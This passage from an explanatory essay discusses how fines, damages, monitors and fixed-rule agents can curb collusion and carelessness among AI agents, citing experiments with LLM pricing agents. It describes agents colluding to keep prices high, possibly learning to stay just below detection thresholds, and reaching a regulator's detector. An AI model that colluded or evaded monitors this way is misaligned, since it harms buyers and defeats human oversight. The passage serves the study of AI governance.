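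The fine can be temporary. If a regulator charges 3.5 until more than three quarters of agents are careful, it can then remove the fine, and care will keep spreading because careful agents now earn more. But if carelessness is profitable enough that each careless agent can take more than 1 from the owner, agents will become careless again soon after the fine ends.

### Written rules and enforced rules

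In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether language model agents respond to a written rule or only to an enforced one. In their simulated market, two firms chose how much of two products to make. Firms in such a market can collude by splitting the products between them, so that each dominates one and keeps its price high. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs.

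One set of firms had no rules, another had a written ban on collusion in its prompts, and a third faced what Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in (such as warned, fined or suspended) and what moves it from one to another. A simple program watched the firms' output for signs of market division. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on how far a case had escalated, with a minimum of $200. A firm could also lose access to the market for several rounds. If it returned to competitive behavior, it could earn credits that reduced its penalties.

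The table shows results from 90 runs under each condition. The collusion score ranges from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the collusion score in all six pairings. The written ban lowered the score from 3.2 to 2.4 for pairs of Grok agents but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Although the firms could read the penalties, the program still had to take action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings.

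These results are less clear than they look, because the program fined firms partly for the same patterns that the score measures. Firms could have learned to avoid those patterns without competing harder on price. The drop in profit doesn't settle this, since it includes the fines. Firms under enforcement also got a notice each round that described their status and how to improve it, so some of the effect may come from repeated, specific advice.

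The experiment rests on a simple condition. If p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, then firms have no reason to collude when

pS ≥ Δπ

If collusion brings an extra 100 and leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty must be at least 200 to cancel the expected gain. The same calculation applies when the penalty is lost standing among peers, but here a human-made institution imposes the penalty, so buyers don't have to rely on what other agents think of the offender.

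### Fines, damages and a new seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways to lower prices in a market with two sellers, both running DeepSeek-V3.1. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. Agents whose prompt told them not to undermine profitability charged $1.73 on average.

| Measure | Average price | Share of the way from competitive to monopoly price | Runs above the competitive price |
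|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| A new seller that sets random prices | $1.33 | −37% | 0 of 7 |

(The last row uses separate benchmarks, because a third seller lowers the competitive price to about $1.38.)

The warning helped more than the written ban did in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, though prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level. When a second prompt reminded agents that lower prices usually sell more, they charged less than the competitive price even without regulation. Garra used one model and only seven runs for each prompt and measure, so the exact figures could easily change.

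The damages worked by reducing the profit agents saw. The higher prices rose above the competitive level, the more likely detection became, and each seller's past overcharges added to what it stood to lose. Agents didn't know the formula, and their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They learned only that high prices had become less profitable. A rule can therefore change agents' conduct even if they don't understand or respect it.

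Another advantage of damages over fixed fines is that they grow with the harm. In a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, which inspired this measure, damages grow with the overcharge and so lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while fixed fines alone don't change it. In the careful–careless game, damages would make a loss of 1,000 to the website owner count a hundred times as much as a loss of 10.

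But Garra's regulator knew the competitive and monopoly prices exactly. A real regulator would have to estimate them from costs and demand that sellers prefer to keep private, and a bad estimate could lead it to punish honest sellers or miss dishonest ones.

The new seller had the largest effect, even though it required no detection. It chose random prices around the old competitive price and didn't try to undercut anyone. A government or a consumer cooperative could do something similar by running its own seller, although it would bear the costs of a real business.

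### Agents with fixed rules

Humans can also influence norms by choosing how some agents behave and keeping those agents from adapting. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models a population in which people help one another according to reputation but keep private opinions of who deserves help. As with groups that keep separate records of reputation, disagreements can multiply until people no longer help those who deserve it.

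Pires and Santos then let people sometimes interact with an artificial agent that follows a fixed rule. They assume that people judge the agent only by what it does, which fits some earlier research on how people judge machines. If the agent always helps, nearly everyone thinks it is good, so almost everyone thinks well of people who help it and badly of people who refuse. People's opinions of one another become more alike, and they can more easily tell who is helpful. A small share of interactions with the agent was enough to raise cooperation under most of the judging rules in the model.

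The people in this model are simulated, so the result is only a hypothesis about how real people would behave. Han and colleagues describe other models in which a few agents bring about large-scale cooperation by helping only those with good reputations. They add that the benefit of agents that always help depends on how strongly people copy whoever is doing best.

A fixed rule can work against people just as easily. In the bargain over 100, suppose one company runs 45% of the agents that website owners meet, and all of them demand 70 whatever happens. An owner who demands 50 gets nothing from those agents and averages 27.5 overall, so she does better by settling for 30. Other companies' agents will soon find that they can demand 70 too. If owners are cautious, a company with only a quarter of the agents could do the same.

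A law could prevent this by forbidding agents to demand more than half. So humans have the most say over norms when they decide which rules agents can't abandon, and much less when a few companies decide for everyone.

### Who would enforce the rules

The main objection to relying on imposed rules is that somebody has to detect violations and be strong enough to punish them. Both are easy in the experiments. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program could monitor everything the firms produced, and no firm could refuse to pay. On DseWiki, by contrast, nobody detected the activity until most of it had ended. If a regulator caught only 1% of careless jobs, it would have to fine operators more than 100 for each job it caught to make care risk-dominant, and an operator that owned only 50 could not pay that fine.

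The power to punish violations is harder to guarantee than the ability to detect them. A fine works only if someone can collect it, and a ban works only if someone can switch the agent off. Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose this power as economies and governments depend less on them. If humans became as weak as the creatures Hume imagined, they could still write rules for AIs but couldn't enforce them.

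One reply is that machines can do much of the detecting. The program that watched the simulated firms used fixed thresholds and no language model, so the firms' arguments couldn't stop it from flagging a violation. The firms might still learn to stay just below the thresholds, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list as a weakness of their approach. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a regulator would also need to prevent agents from gaining access to its detector.

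Regulators could also get help from insiders. Competition authorities often reduce the penalty for the first member of a cartel to confess, and researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI agents. Such arrangements suit collusion well because each seller already has something to gain by betraying the others. They would help less with careless crawlers, which have no secret agreement to expose and gain nothing when another crawler is penalized.

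The calculation about temporary fines partly answers the worry about power. Where agents do at least as well by being careful, humans could establish careful behavior while they can still enforce it. A large population that starts out careful can then stay that way for a very long time without further enforcement. This would make the next few years unusually important, since the customs humans establish now might outlast their ability to enforce them.

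The same answer doesn't work when the harm is profitable. Colluding sellers would raise their prices again soon after the fines stopped, and agents that could profit by taking from website owners would start doing so again. To prevent this, humans would have to keep control of something agents need, such as the accounts that hold their money or the computers they run on.
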